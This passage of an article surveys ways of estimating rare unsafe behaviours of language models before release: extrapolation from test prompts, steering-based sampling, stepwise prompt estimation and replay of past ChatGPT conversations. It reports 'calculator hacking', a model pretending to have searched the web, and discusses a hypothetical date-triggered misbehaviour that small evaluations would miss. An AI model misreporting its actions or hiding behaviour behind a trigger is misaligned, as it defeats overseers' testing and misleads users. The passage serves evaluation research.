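Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler statistical model's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error because they make a language model seem safer than it is.

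Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the riskiest test prompts already show the trend. A sharp cutoff can break the second assumption even if the first holds. Suppose a model behaves badly only when the prompt contains a particular date, which occurs in one prompt in a million. A test with 1,000 prompts misses that date 99.9% of the time, and the other prompts' scores are unaffected by it. The forecast could look excellent, but ten million real prompts would include the date about ten times.

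Other methods make rare events easier to measure, but their results depend on the distribution they sample from. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses activation steering to create an unsafe version of a model, samples responses from it and corrects for the difference from the original model. With 500 samples, it can estimate the probability of an unsafe response to a given prompt when that probability is about 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of producing one such response in 500 tries.

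Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompt instead. They break a rare event into steps of increasing severity and multiply the probabilities of the steps. For example, if three steps each keep the worst 10% of prompts and 20% of the final group reach the target severity, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They measured runaway output length and repetition, and the estimates varied greatly with how they generated the prompts. They therefore present the estimates as a standard for comparing models, not as forecasts of how often users will see the behaviour.

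Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replay past ChatGPT conversations to get closer to real use. They remove the old model's last response, have the new model write another and count how often it misbehaves. After the release, they compare these predicted rates with the actual ones. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour across four GPT-5-series releases. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

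The simulation's predictions of the actual rates were less consistent. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

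A more basic difficulty is that simulations can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues also warn that the way people use a model changes over time, especially when it gains new abilities.

Replayed conversations also come from the past, so they are poorly suited to finding a rule that takes effect at a future date. A developer could combine the two approaches by replaying the same conversations with a series of later dates in the system prompt and, where possible, later news. This would test the suspected parameter, the date, in thousands of realistic conversations instead of a handful of handwritten templates.
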